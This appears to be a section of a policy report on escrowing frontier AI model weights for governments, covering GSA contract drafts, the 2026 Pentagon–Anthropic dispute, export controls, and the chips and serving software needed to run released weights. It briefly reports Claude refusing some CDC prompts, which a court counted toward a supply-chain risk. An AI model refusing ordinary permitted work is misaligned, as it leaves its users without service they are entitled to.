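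Unlike escrow, the pledge leaves Anthropic as both owner and keeper of the weights, and it gives customers no right to a copy or even to renewed access. The minimum period also ends when the company does, which is when an escrow customer would need the deposit. The pledge could still be useful to someone negotiating a real escrow agreement. A developer that already stores its old models can't easily argue that keeping a retired version is a technical burden, so the negotiation can turn to who else may use it and when.

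### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, published a draft contract clause for AI on 6 March 2026 and a heavily revised version on 17 June. Neither draft set up an escrow of weights, but comparing them shows which continuity rights the government asked for and which it gave up after companies objected.

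GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to the AI system that lasted as long as the contract and covered "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, but the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights. The licence did not include a copy of the model, so it would not have kept the system available if the servers stopped.

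The portability terms mostly covered the government's data. Vendors had to provide tools to export conversations, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases in open formats, with enough information to rebuild them in another system. They also had to avoid proprietary formats that would tie the government to one vendor. These terms would preserve the tax agency's letters and reference material but not the model that wrote the letters.

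The government would own any model fine-tuned specifically for it, while the vendor kept the base model. When the contract ended, the vendor would have to delete the fine-tuned model from its systems unless the government directed otherwise. The export provision covered data and content but did not clearly include custom weights. An agency could therefore have owned a fine-tuned model, failed to ask for a copy in time, and then received a certificate confirming its deletion. Even with a copy, the agency might have had no right to run the base model it depended on.

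The March draft required the vendor to use "reasonable effort" to give the government at least thirty days with a major new version of a model before withdrawing the old one, or fifteen days for a minor version. That might be enough time to test a simple chatbot, but probably not a system that prepares legal notices. If the old model were withdrawn suddenly, the government would not have both versions to compare, and the draft did not provide for a stored copy to use instead.

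After strong industry objections, the June draft gave the government fewer rights. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA dropped both the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on discretionary refusals. The revised licence covered only the use of commercially available features for work defined in the contract or order. Vendors had to give at least thirty days' notice of a planned material change, such as replacing a model.

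The June draft also stated that contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency therefore could not use the clause to demand that a vendor put its weights in escrow, though the vendor could still agree to do so in a separate contract.

The March version also let the two sides revise its intellectual property, portability and change-management terms for an individual order. Pullin and colleagues note that the June version had no equivalent and required written authorisation from the contracting officer for any adjustment. An agency that wanted escrow would therefore do better to plan it before issuing the contract than to count on adding it to a later order. GSA accepted comments on the draft until 3 August 2026.

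### Why vendors object

Trade secrecy is the obvious objection. A developer can spend enormous sums on a model whose value lies largely in files that a thief could copy. Insurance Journal (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at more than $900 billion in June 2026. No escrow company could compensate a developer of that size for leaked weights, even without the usual cap on liability. Supporters of escrow can correctly reply that banks and software companies already entrust valuable secrets to others, and that confidentiality terms can preserve a trade secret in law, but the practical risk still depends on how well the agent can protect the files.

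Developers also lose control over how others use the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the number of requests, detect and investigate abuse, improve safeguards, and revoke access or withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the company can no longer do any of this for that copy. The recipient can also change the model, remove its safety mechanisms or pass it on, without the company's knowledge.

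Releasing the weights to one government carries less risk of misuse by strangers than publishing them, because the developer knows who received the copy and can hold that government to a contract. This argument is weaker if the developer mainly objects to what the government itself might do. Logs and inspections could help determine whether the government had broken its promises, though a military customer may refuse to let a private company inspect secret work.

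*The End of the Foundation Model Era* rejects the developer's claim to this control altogether. It compares an AI supplier embedded in critical operations to a utility, which cannot choose which lawful customers to serve. On this view, a vendor's power to change or withdraw a model is a supply-chain risk, whatever the vendor's current policy. The disagreement is partly about who should decide on dangerous but lawful uses. Someone who trusts elected governments and courts to set the limits will find the case for releasing weights stronger than someone who sees the developer's refusal as a needed check on those institutions.

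Liability is a separate problem because many government suppliers don't own the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that companies that only integrate or use a model cannot control its developer. The coalition, an association of government contractors, wants contractors protected from liability when a model provider refuses to change its terms or disclose proprietary information. It was writing about data handling and oversight, but the argument applies at least as strongly to weights, because a small contractor that promised to deposit another company's model would be in breach as soon as it signed.

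An escrow agreement can include the developer as a party and transfer responsibility to the government once the weights are released, so that the developer does not pay for harm caused by a copy it can no longer update. The developer might still want the government to cover the cost of lawsuits, since an injured person may sue the company whose name is on the model.

The coalition also warns that overly broad demands could discourage contractors from using AI in government work. North Carolina's experience with Diebold suggests that a supplier may leave. A government can make escrow more attractive to suppliers by paying for the deposit, limiting it to one version at a time and accepting a delay before the newest model enters escrow. Proponents may have to accept the delay, since a six-month-old model is much less valuable to a competitor but could still keep many public services running.

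### From a negotiated licence to compulsion

The simplest legal route is a negotiated licence. The government agrees to buy a certain amount of AI, and the developer agrees to deposit its weights in escrow and grant a licence now that the government can use once the weights are released. Chatham House suggests that countries with something a developer or a superpower needs, such as energy or specialised hardware, offer it in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. The same bargain could include a deposit, and a group of countries negotiating together might get better terms.

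A standard procurement clause would go further, because every vendor would have to accept escrow to win certain contracts. Agencies would not have to negotiate escrow individually, but the changes to GSA's clause show how quickly the government can scale back its demands once vendors object. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, considers regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate" for governing AI. Another weakness is that an escrow clause would bind only companies that want the contracts.

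The US government has stronger means of pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes NSPM-11 as an attempt by a government that cannot outbuild companies to gain leverage over them. According to Insurance Journal, the June order was evidence that the administration would use extraordinary powers against developers, despite an earlier promise not to force compliance. But ordering a company to stop supplying a model is very different from ordering it to hand over a copy.

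The Defense Production Act of 1950 might be used for the latter purpose. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders, though Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. The regulations normally allow a company to reject an order for something it does not supply, so a developer that had only sold access through an API could argue that weights are not one of its products. That argument would be harder for a developer that had already installed a copy on government servers.

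Other laws would help less. Federal law lets the US government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission, and the owner can then sue for compensation, but it does not oblige anyone to hand over a secret file. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Constitution. A developer forced to surrender its weights could therefore demand payment, and a court would have to value one of the country's most valuable assets. Congress could require deposits by law and set the terms of compensation in advance, which would at least avoid a dispute over an old statute during an emergency.

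A foreign government has much less power to compel escrow. It can make escrow a condition of selling to its public bodies, or even of operating in its market, but it cannot easily seize files that the developer keeps in the United States. Even if the developer agreed, the developer might still need a US export licence. For most countries, then, escrowing American frontier weights requires consent from both the developer and the US government, and the two may refuse for different reasons.

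## Whether release conditions would have fired in the 2026 cut-offs

Twice in 2026, customers lost access to frontier models even though the developer was solvent and willing to keep supplying them. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's models off its systems in March after a dispute over permitted uses. In June, a US export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. Ordinary release conditions assume the vendor has failed in some way, so they fit both events badly.

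### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and attack it without human direction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

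In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, instructed it to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept such a term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without its restrictions on use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

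The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by the start of September. One estimate was that replacing Claude on classified networks would take three months or more, so the deadline left some margin, though perhaps not much.

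Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude. On 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would normally want to do before losing a model.

### Testing the usual conditions

If the Pentagon had signed an ordinary escrow agreement for Claude, none of the usual release conditions would have been met. Anthropic was not insolvent, had not closed or changed owners, and had not withdrawn the product. The nearest condition would have been failure to support, but Anthropic was still supplying the model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Anthropic had refused to accept a new contract term, but that is not a breach of the old contract.

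A specially written release condition might have covered the refusal. But the Pentagon had just formally declared that using Anthropic's products was a national security risk, and it would have had to exempt the released weights from its own removal order. Ending the licence might also have ended the escrow agreement, and the deposit would then normally have gone back to Anthropic.

The dispute could also have affected the escrow agent. On 27 February Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. An agent with Pentagon contracts might have felt obliged to stop holding the deposit. Judge Rita Lin of the California court blocked the ban on 26 March, nearly four weeks later. An escrow agreement should therefore name a successor agent, which may need to be one that doesn't sell to the same government.

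### Whether Anthropic could disable a running copy

A customer with a working copy needs escrow much more if the vendor can switch that copy off. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in the memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations.

Anthropic told the courts that it gave the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and that after deployment it could not access, alter or shut down that copy. The copy did not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before the Pentagon approved it for use. Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted this evidence, and noted that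 the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

The government then put more weight on what Anthropic might do before delivery, arguing that the company could secretly change a model's behaviour to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments". According to the law firm Jones Walker, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

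The appeals court eventually ruled for the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that remain "trapped in amber".

This is a serious problem for escrow. A deposit is also a fixed copy, so it protects a customer from interference with the current version but cannot supply the next one. The Pentagon already had a copy that Anthropic apparently couldn't interfere with, and it still considered itself dependent on the company.

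### What the two courts decided

Anthropic won in California on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September, in courts applying different laws. In the California case, Judge Lin considered a procurement statute that defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that Anthropic did not meet that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

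The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that law, the risk can come from "any person", not just an adversary, and can include changes to a product that keep it from doing something the customer needs. The court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, relying partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

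The California ruling describes one such incident in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

The appeals court's majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented and thought the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on how the government uses its product. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

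The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

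If the ruling stands, it will affect how governments and developers negotiate escrow. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling conflates transparent licence terms with hostile acts. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern seems justified. An escrow licence could limit the purposes for which a government may use released weights. A developer that enforced those limits might be labelled a supply chain risk, even if the government had agreed to them. That risk would give the government more leverage in the negotiation, but it would also give the developer less reason to trust the limits that made it willing to deposit its weights.

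### What escrow could have added

Escrow would have been more useful if Anthropic had stopped all service and support on 27 February. If the contract had made thirty days without support a release condition, and the release procedure had taken seventeen days, as in the tax agency example, a customer would have received the deposit around 15 April. A user of the hosted service would have gone without Claude for about seven weeks, and then needed time to install it. If replacing Claude took three months, the customer might have been able to use the deposit for part of that time.

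The Pentagon's classified copy could have kept running throughout if the licence allowed it. Escrow could have added materials for repairs, a spare set of weights in case a contractor's platform failed, and rights that the Pentagon may not have had. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade military AI systems without their participation. These rights would matter in a dispute over uses because the deposited weights would contain the same trained refusals as the running model. A customer that wanted to remove the refusals would need both permission and engineers to retrain the model.

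The government worried about losing Anthropic's help during the phase-out, and Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not cooperate. A clause requiring six months of support after termination would have addressed this more directly than escrow. Anthropic would probably have accepted it, since it was already offering to help with the transition.

A deposit would also have gone out of date quickly. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's announcement, Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. A deposit of the models on sale in February would not have given those agencies Mythos.

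### The export directive of 12 June

The second interruption began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company had received an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to the two models. Anthropic called the directive disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

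The directive was aimed at foreign nationals, but American customers lost the models too. An online service can estimate a user's location much more easily than it can establish their citizenship. *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* (Wright, 2026) described complaints that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, appeared to covertly flag users in China by signs such as their time zone. A time zone cannot distinguish an American in Beijing from a Chinese citizen, or identify a foreign national in Chicago.

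Customers could hardly have foreseen the directive, which *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The suspension lasted at least twelve days. Both models were still withdrawn on 24 June, when *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against the government over the restriction.

An escrow agreement with the usual conditions would have been slow to release the weights. The table shows when a customer could have received them under three possible conditions, if it demanded them on the first permitted day and followed the procedure in the tax agency example. The dates assume that the service remained suspended and that no law prevented the release.

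| Release condition | First day to demand release | Release if nobody objects | Release after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service stopped for ten days | 23 June | 9 July | 12 August |
| Legal prohibition lasting more than fourteen days | 27 June | 13 July | 16 August |
| Failure to support, thirty days after notice | 13 July | 29 July | 1 September |

Anthropic could also have argued that obeying a government order was not a failure to support the product. Commercial contracts often excuse a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control, including government action. A customer that wants protection from such orders should tie release to the loss of service, whatever the cause.

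Escrow would have worked best for American customers, whom the directive affected only incidentally. They would have had a stronger claim than foreign customers because the directive did not prohibit Americans from using the models. A US agency could probably have received the weights lawfully if it kept foreign nationals away from them.

### Whether a release abroad would be an export

Releasing the weights to a foreign government would probably have been a forbidden export. The directive stopped foreign nationals from sending prompts to a model on Anthropic's servers. A copy of the weights gives the recipient much more than that, so it would be strange for the US government to forbid hosted access but allow a permanent transfer of the model.

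The beneficiary might argue that the export took place earlier, when Anthropic sent the deposit abroad with permission. This argument is stronger if the original licence expressly covered a later release, as recommended above for copies on an ally's territory. But US export rules can also apply to American technology after it leaves the country, including when it passes to a new user or a third country, and the US government can suspend or revoke an export licence. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to escrowed model weights.

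An American agent would need a licence too. Even handing the weights to the foreign government's staff in Washington could count as an export, because US rules treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

An agent outside US jurisdiction would have more practical freedom. If it held both the encrypted weights and the keys, it could release the model without any action by Anthropic, and a local court might order it to do so. But this would not make the release lawful in the United States. The US government could cut the agent off from American technology, and few escrow companies could easily do without American software, cloud services or customers. Anthropic would also risk penalties if it helped, for example by supplying a missing key or explaining how to install the model.

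A beneficiary government that used the weights in defiance of an American order might lose access to future models or to the chips it needs to run the escrowed one. It might accept that risk during a war, but probably not to avoid a few weeks without an AI service. A foreign escrow agent is therefore more useful in a lasting break with the United States than in an interruption like the one in June.

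A copy already running abroad would have been harder to interrupt. If a foreign ministry had held Fable 5 on the same technical terms as the Pentagon held Claude Gov, Anthropic could not have switched it off. The US government might still have told the ministry to stop using it, but the ministry would have kept a working service while the two governments negotiated.

### Which events would release a deposit

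If sabotage or war destroyed the developer's data centres, customers would lose the hosted model immediately, but an ordinary failure-to-support clause would still require notice and a waiting period. The developer could argue that the contract excused a failure caused by war. The same attack might damage the escrow agent's site, and a government at war might take over the computers a customer had planned to use.

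Retiring a model can also fall outside the standard wording. A clause that applies when the vendor "ends the product" may not apply when the vendor withdraws one version but still sells its successor.

The times below use the same seventeen-day procedure and, for failure to support, a thirty-day wait. They run from the event to delivery of the deposit and do not include the time to install the model.

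| Event | Does a standard clause fire? | How fast? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Usually, but a clause triggered only by bankruptcy is open to challenge | About 17 days if nobody objects, possibly months in bankruptcy | The trustee or bankruptcy court |
| Retired model | Only if the clause covers individual versions | About 17 days after support ends | The developer, by arguing that a successor continues the product |
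| Use dispute | No, while the developer keeps to the existing contract | No release | The developer, or a customer that bans the model itself |
| Government order | Perhaps, if failure to support includes failures required by law | About 47 days, if the release is lawful | The government that issued the order, or an agent bound by it |
| Sabotage or war | Perhaps, unless the contract excuses the failure | About 47 days, if the agent and deposit survive | The developer, or a government using emergency powers |

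## Hardware and serving software needed to run released weights

The delivery times above only cover the period until the beneficiary receives the files. The beneficiary then has to turn them into a working service, which requires many expensive chips and a lot of software that a weights file does not contain. Developers of closed models publish little about this work, so most of the evidence comes from companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

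### From a file to an answer

Before a newly installed model can summarize a letter for an employee of the tax agency, the agency's software has to load the model's weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up 1,561 gigabytes (GB) in 96 files, according to the cloud company Spheron. The software also needs the code for the model's architecture, which is separate from the weights.

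No single chip can hold a model of this size, so the software splits it across several. One method, tensor parallelism, gives each chip a slice of every layer. Each chip does part of a multiplication, and the chips then combine their results. Another method works for models with a common design called mixture of experts. In these models, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights (the experts), and only a few are used for each token, a short piece of text produced by the tokenizer. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. The software can put different experts on different chips, but those chips have to exchange data constantly over a very fast network.

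When the letter arrives, the software uses a pattern of markers called the chat template to separate the employee's request from the model's answer. The tokenizer converts the text into numbered tokens, and the model processes the whole prompt at once in a phase called prefill. It keeps intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the letter again for each new token. In the next phase, decode, it generates the summary one token at a time. Prefill mostly requires arithmetic, while the speed of decode depends more on how fast the chips can read the weights and cache from memory.

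A draft model, a small model that predicts several tokens ahead so that the large one can check them together, can speed up decoding. On 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, this raised K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second for each user. The draft model is a separate file, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* requires every machine to have it and the same build of the software.

A scheduler combines requests from many users so that the chips can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But a long new prompt can interrupt answers that other users are waiting for. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how SGLang, another open-source engine, avoids this by processing prompts (prefill) and generating answers (decode) on separate servers. SGLang can also copy the busiest experts onto several chips. It chooses them from usage statistics that should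 closely match the real workload, which a beneficiary wouldn't have until its staff had used the model for a while.

| Step | What it needs besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Loading | Architecture code, configuration files and a compatible serving engine |
| Splitting | A plan for dividing the model, communication software and a fast network |
| Processing the prompt | The tokenizer, the chat template and kernels written for the chip |
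| Generating tokens | Settings for how randomly to pick each token, memory for the cache and often a draft model |
| Scheduling | Software for batching and routing, and statistics on which experts are busy |
| Returning the answer | Code that recognizes and checks the model's requests to other programs |

### Whether the model fits in memory

The memory needed for the weights is easy to estimate:

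memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight / 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes 1,000 GB at 8 bits per weight and 500 GB at 4 bits. The table compares these sizes with two servers that hold eight Nvidia chips each. The H200 is an older chip that is still common, and the B300 is a current one.

| Server | Total memory | Left over at 8 bits | Left over at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
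| Eight H200s, 141 GB each | 1,128 GB | 128 GB | 628 GB |
| Eight B300s, 288 GB each | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB | 1,804 GB |

The remaining memory has to hold the cache and the working space for calculations. If each token takes 70 kilobytes of cache, which is realistic for a compact design, a letter and its summary totaling 4,000 tokens need 0.28 GB. If working space takes a tenth of the server's memory, the H200 server could handle about 50 such letters at once at 8 bits, or about 1,800 at 4 bits. The B300 server could handle about 3,800 at 8 bits.

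A single 128,000-token document would use 9 GB, more than half of the H200 server's cache space at 8 bits. This estimate is consistent with Moonshot's advice for its earlier trillion-parameter model, K2. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives 16 H200s as the smallest cluster for 8-bit weights and prompts of that length.

The formula gives a minimum file size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each it should take 1,400 GB, but the actual file is about 1,560 GB. 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, and some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision. A buyer who relied on the formula might order a server with eight B200 chips, which have at most 192 GB each, or 1,536 GB in total. Spheron warns that K3 will not load on such a server.

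A cluster with enough memory to hold a model may still be unable to run it. Twenty-four H100 chips with 80 GB each could hold K3, with 359 GB to spare. But Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) explains that tensor parallelism has to split two of the model's dimensions, 96 and 7,168, evenly across the chips. Because 7,168 is not divisible by 24, the smallest workable number is 32. For production use, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips, according to the hosting company Northflank.

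A government without enough memory to run the weights could store them with fewer bits, but it would have to test the result. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open Swiss model, says outside contributors found 8-bit versions almost as good as the original. But when they stored the smaller model's attention layers in a 4-bit format, its calculations produced invalid numbers.

### Matching DeepSeek's serving system

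In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of how it served its V3 and R1 models, whose weights it had already released. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) summarizes a day's traffic. DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips, to process 608 billion input tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens. A disk cache held 56 percent of the input, so the service did not have to recompute it. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, and each decoding server generated about 14,800 tokens a second.

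About two months later, the SGLang team nearly matched DeepSeek's performance on twelve servers with eight H100s each. Each server could process 52,300 input tokens a second or generate 22,300. In tests that copied DeepSeek's own, SGLang came within 5.6 percent of the official rate for prefill and 6.6 percent for decode. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team tested the two phases separately, assumed a perfectly even load in the prefill comparison, and, in the decode comparison, simulated one of DeepSeek's techniques instead of running it.

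Outsiders can learn to serve a large model about as efficiently as its developer, but those who did so with DeepSeek's model could rely on methods DeepSeek had explained and libraries it had released for communication between chips, fast matrix multiplication and balancing load among the model's experts. With these methods, their servers generated 5.2 times as many tokens as with a simpler way of splitting the model across chips. A government that received the weights without the developer's serving stack might get the model working but need about five times as many chips to generate the same amount of text.

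Performance also depends on which chips the government can get. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia made the H20 for China with far less computing power than the H100. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that an eight-chip H20 server generated 5,700 tokens a second with DeepSeek's R1. That is about a quarter of the H100 rate, though the H20 test used prompts twice as long.

### How many servers a government would need

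These rates allow a rough estimate for a government with one million staff. It rests on the following assumptions:

- each employee's requests generate 20,000 tokens a day, or roughly 15,000 words;
- demand at the busiest time is four times the average over 24 hours;
- the service takes in 3.6 tokens for every token it generates, and a cache saves 56 percent of the work on them, as at DeepSeek;
- the model is about as demanding as DeepSeek's V3, and each eight-chip H100 server reaches the rates that the SGLang team measured;
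- there are no spare servers for breakdowns or maintenance.

Staff would generate 20 billion tokens a day, an average of about 231,500 a second. The peak would be four times that, or 926,000 a second. Each server decodes 22,282 tokens a second, so generation at peak would need 42 servers. Processing the prompts would need another 29.

A peak factor of four is modest. If everyone works the same eight hours, average demand during those hours is already three times the 24-hour average, so a factor of four only covers peaks up to a third above that level.

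Agents use far more tokens because they work through many steps and may run for hours without anyone reading the intermediate text. The second column assumes 100 times as much use, with everything else unchanged. The rent is based on $2 per chip per hour, the price that DeepSeek assumed and that Hyperstack charged for interruptible H100s in July 2026.

| | Chat and drafting | Agents |
|---|---|---|
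| Tokens generated per day | 20 billion | 2 trillion |
| Peak tokens generated per second | 926,000 | 92.6 million |
| Servers for generation | 42 | 4,156 |
| Servers for prompts | 29 | 2,804 |
| Total chips | 568 | 55,680 |
| Annual rent | about $10 million | about $975 million |

Without the cache, chat would need 107 servers instead of 71, and agents would need 10,564 instead of 6,960. DeepSeek's actual traffic also suggests that chat would need more than 71. DeepSeek generated 168 billion tokens a day on 227 servers. At that rate, 20 billion tokens a day would take 27 servers on average and 108 at a fourfold peak. A government should therefore probably plan for at least 100 servers for the chat service, plus spares.

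The most uncertain assumption is how fast each employee's answer appears. A server can generate more text in total if it works on many answers at once, but each answer takes longer. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per chip, but only 74.2 when each user has to receive 50 tokens a second. A government that insisted on quick answers could need many times more H100s than the table shows. Newer chips handle this tradeoff much better, although a frontier model may also need more computing power than V3. K3, for example, uses 104 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many.

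The chat service looks affordable, and even a much larger one would fall within Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic capacity. The agents would cost far more, and their 55,680 chips would require about 121 megawatts of electricity if each used 2.17 kilowatts including data centre overhead. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) gives that figure for Nvidia's B200. Agents can do some of their work overnight, and if the government spread their work evenly over the day, it would need about 1,740 servers instead of 6,960.

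These chips may also be hard to find in an emergency, when other customers who have lost the same model are looking for them too. Even Moonshot ran short of capacity in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). A government that waits for the release before reserving hardware could have the weights for months without being able to run the model for its staff.

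### New models and unfamiliar chips

Outsiders can start serving a very large model quickly when preparation has gone well, as they did with K3. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, and by the next day Hyperstack was running the model on 32 H100s. Its SGLang server was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after launch. Umans AI, a hosting company, served K3 on the day of its release without an agreement with Moonshot or an advance briefing (*Kimi K3 from day zero*).

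But both companies relied on engines that others had adapted beforehand. vLLM's developers worked with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD to support K3 before its release, while selected partners tested the code (vLLM, 2026). Supporting K3 took real work because its design is unconventional in several ways, whereas its predecessor, K2.5, closely resembled models that SGLang already served well (LMSYS, 2026).

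Kimi K3 didn't work on every combination of chip and serving engine. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user reports that the model ran with SGLang but failed with vLLM, which had a memory bug when loading the weights on those chips. The weights took up about 103 GB on each chip, leaving about 38 GB for everything else.

Moonshot released the weights of its current large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model again has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the loading instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, users should let their software run custom code that comes with the model. A beneficiary would need the equivalent code in its deposit and would have to decide whether to trust that code on a government network.

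Public inference engines would not support a closed frontier model on the day it left escrow. The developer could adapt one in advance and deposit the result, or deposit its own serving stack. If the deposited stack runs only on certain chips, the government needs those chips or engineers who can rewrite the kernels for other hardware.

Rewriting kernels for a different chip can take weeks, even for the chip's own manufacturer. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Shan and colleagues tested it on different chips from the day of its release. vLLM and SGLang worked well on Nvidia's chips immediately. On AMD's MI355X, the only working setup gave each user one or two tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. AMD's engineers increased the chip's throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mostly by replacing generic code with kernels written for the MI355X.

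An engine can also produce bad output without an error message. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own engine, was written for models in which a certain dimension is 4,096, but in V4 Pro it is 7,168. At first, a check stopped the engine from running the model. Nvidia's engineers removed the check, and the engine then ran but corrupted the model's calculations. The mistake went unnoticed for about a week, until SemiAnalysis found and fixed it. A ministry that tested only whether its model answered would not have detected the mistake.

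### Different answers from the same weights

Many companies host the same open-weight models and sell access to them, so researchers can compare the results each company gets from identical files. Moonshot began making these comparisons after users complained about K2's tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to another program, for instance to look up a taxpayer's record. If a field is missing or misnamed, the other program can't carry out the request.

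Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with Moonshot's own service. In November 2025, five outside hosts formatted every tool call correctly with the September version of K2, while the worst formatted 72 percent correctly. Groq formatted every call correctly but scored 69.5 on whether the model called tools at the right times, below the 80 that Moonshot considered acceptable.

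vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how such differences arise. An engineer ran the September version of K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls from the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

- vLLM dropped a setting that the chat template needed to mark the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it.
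- vLLM changed the form of empty messages, and the template then inserted stray code into the prompt.
- vLLM rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format. Moonshot's service avoided this problem by correcting the labels in earlier messages before the model saw them.

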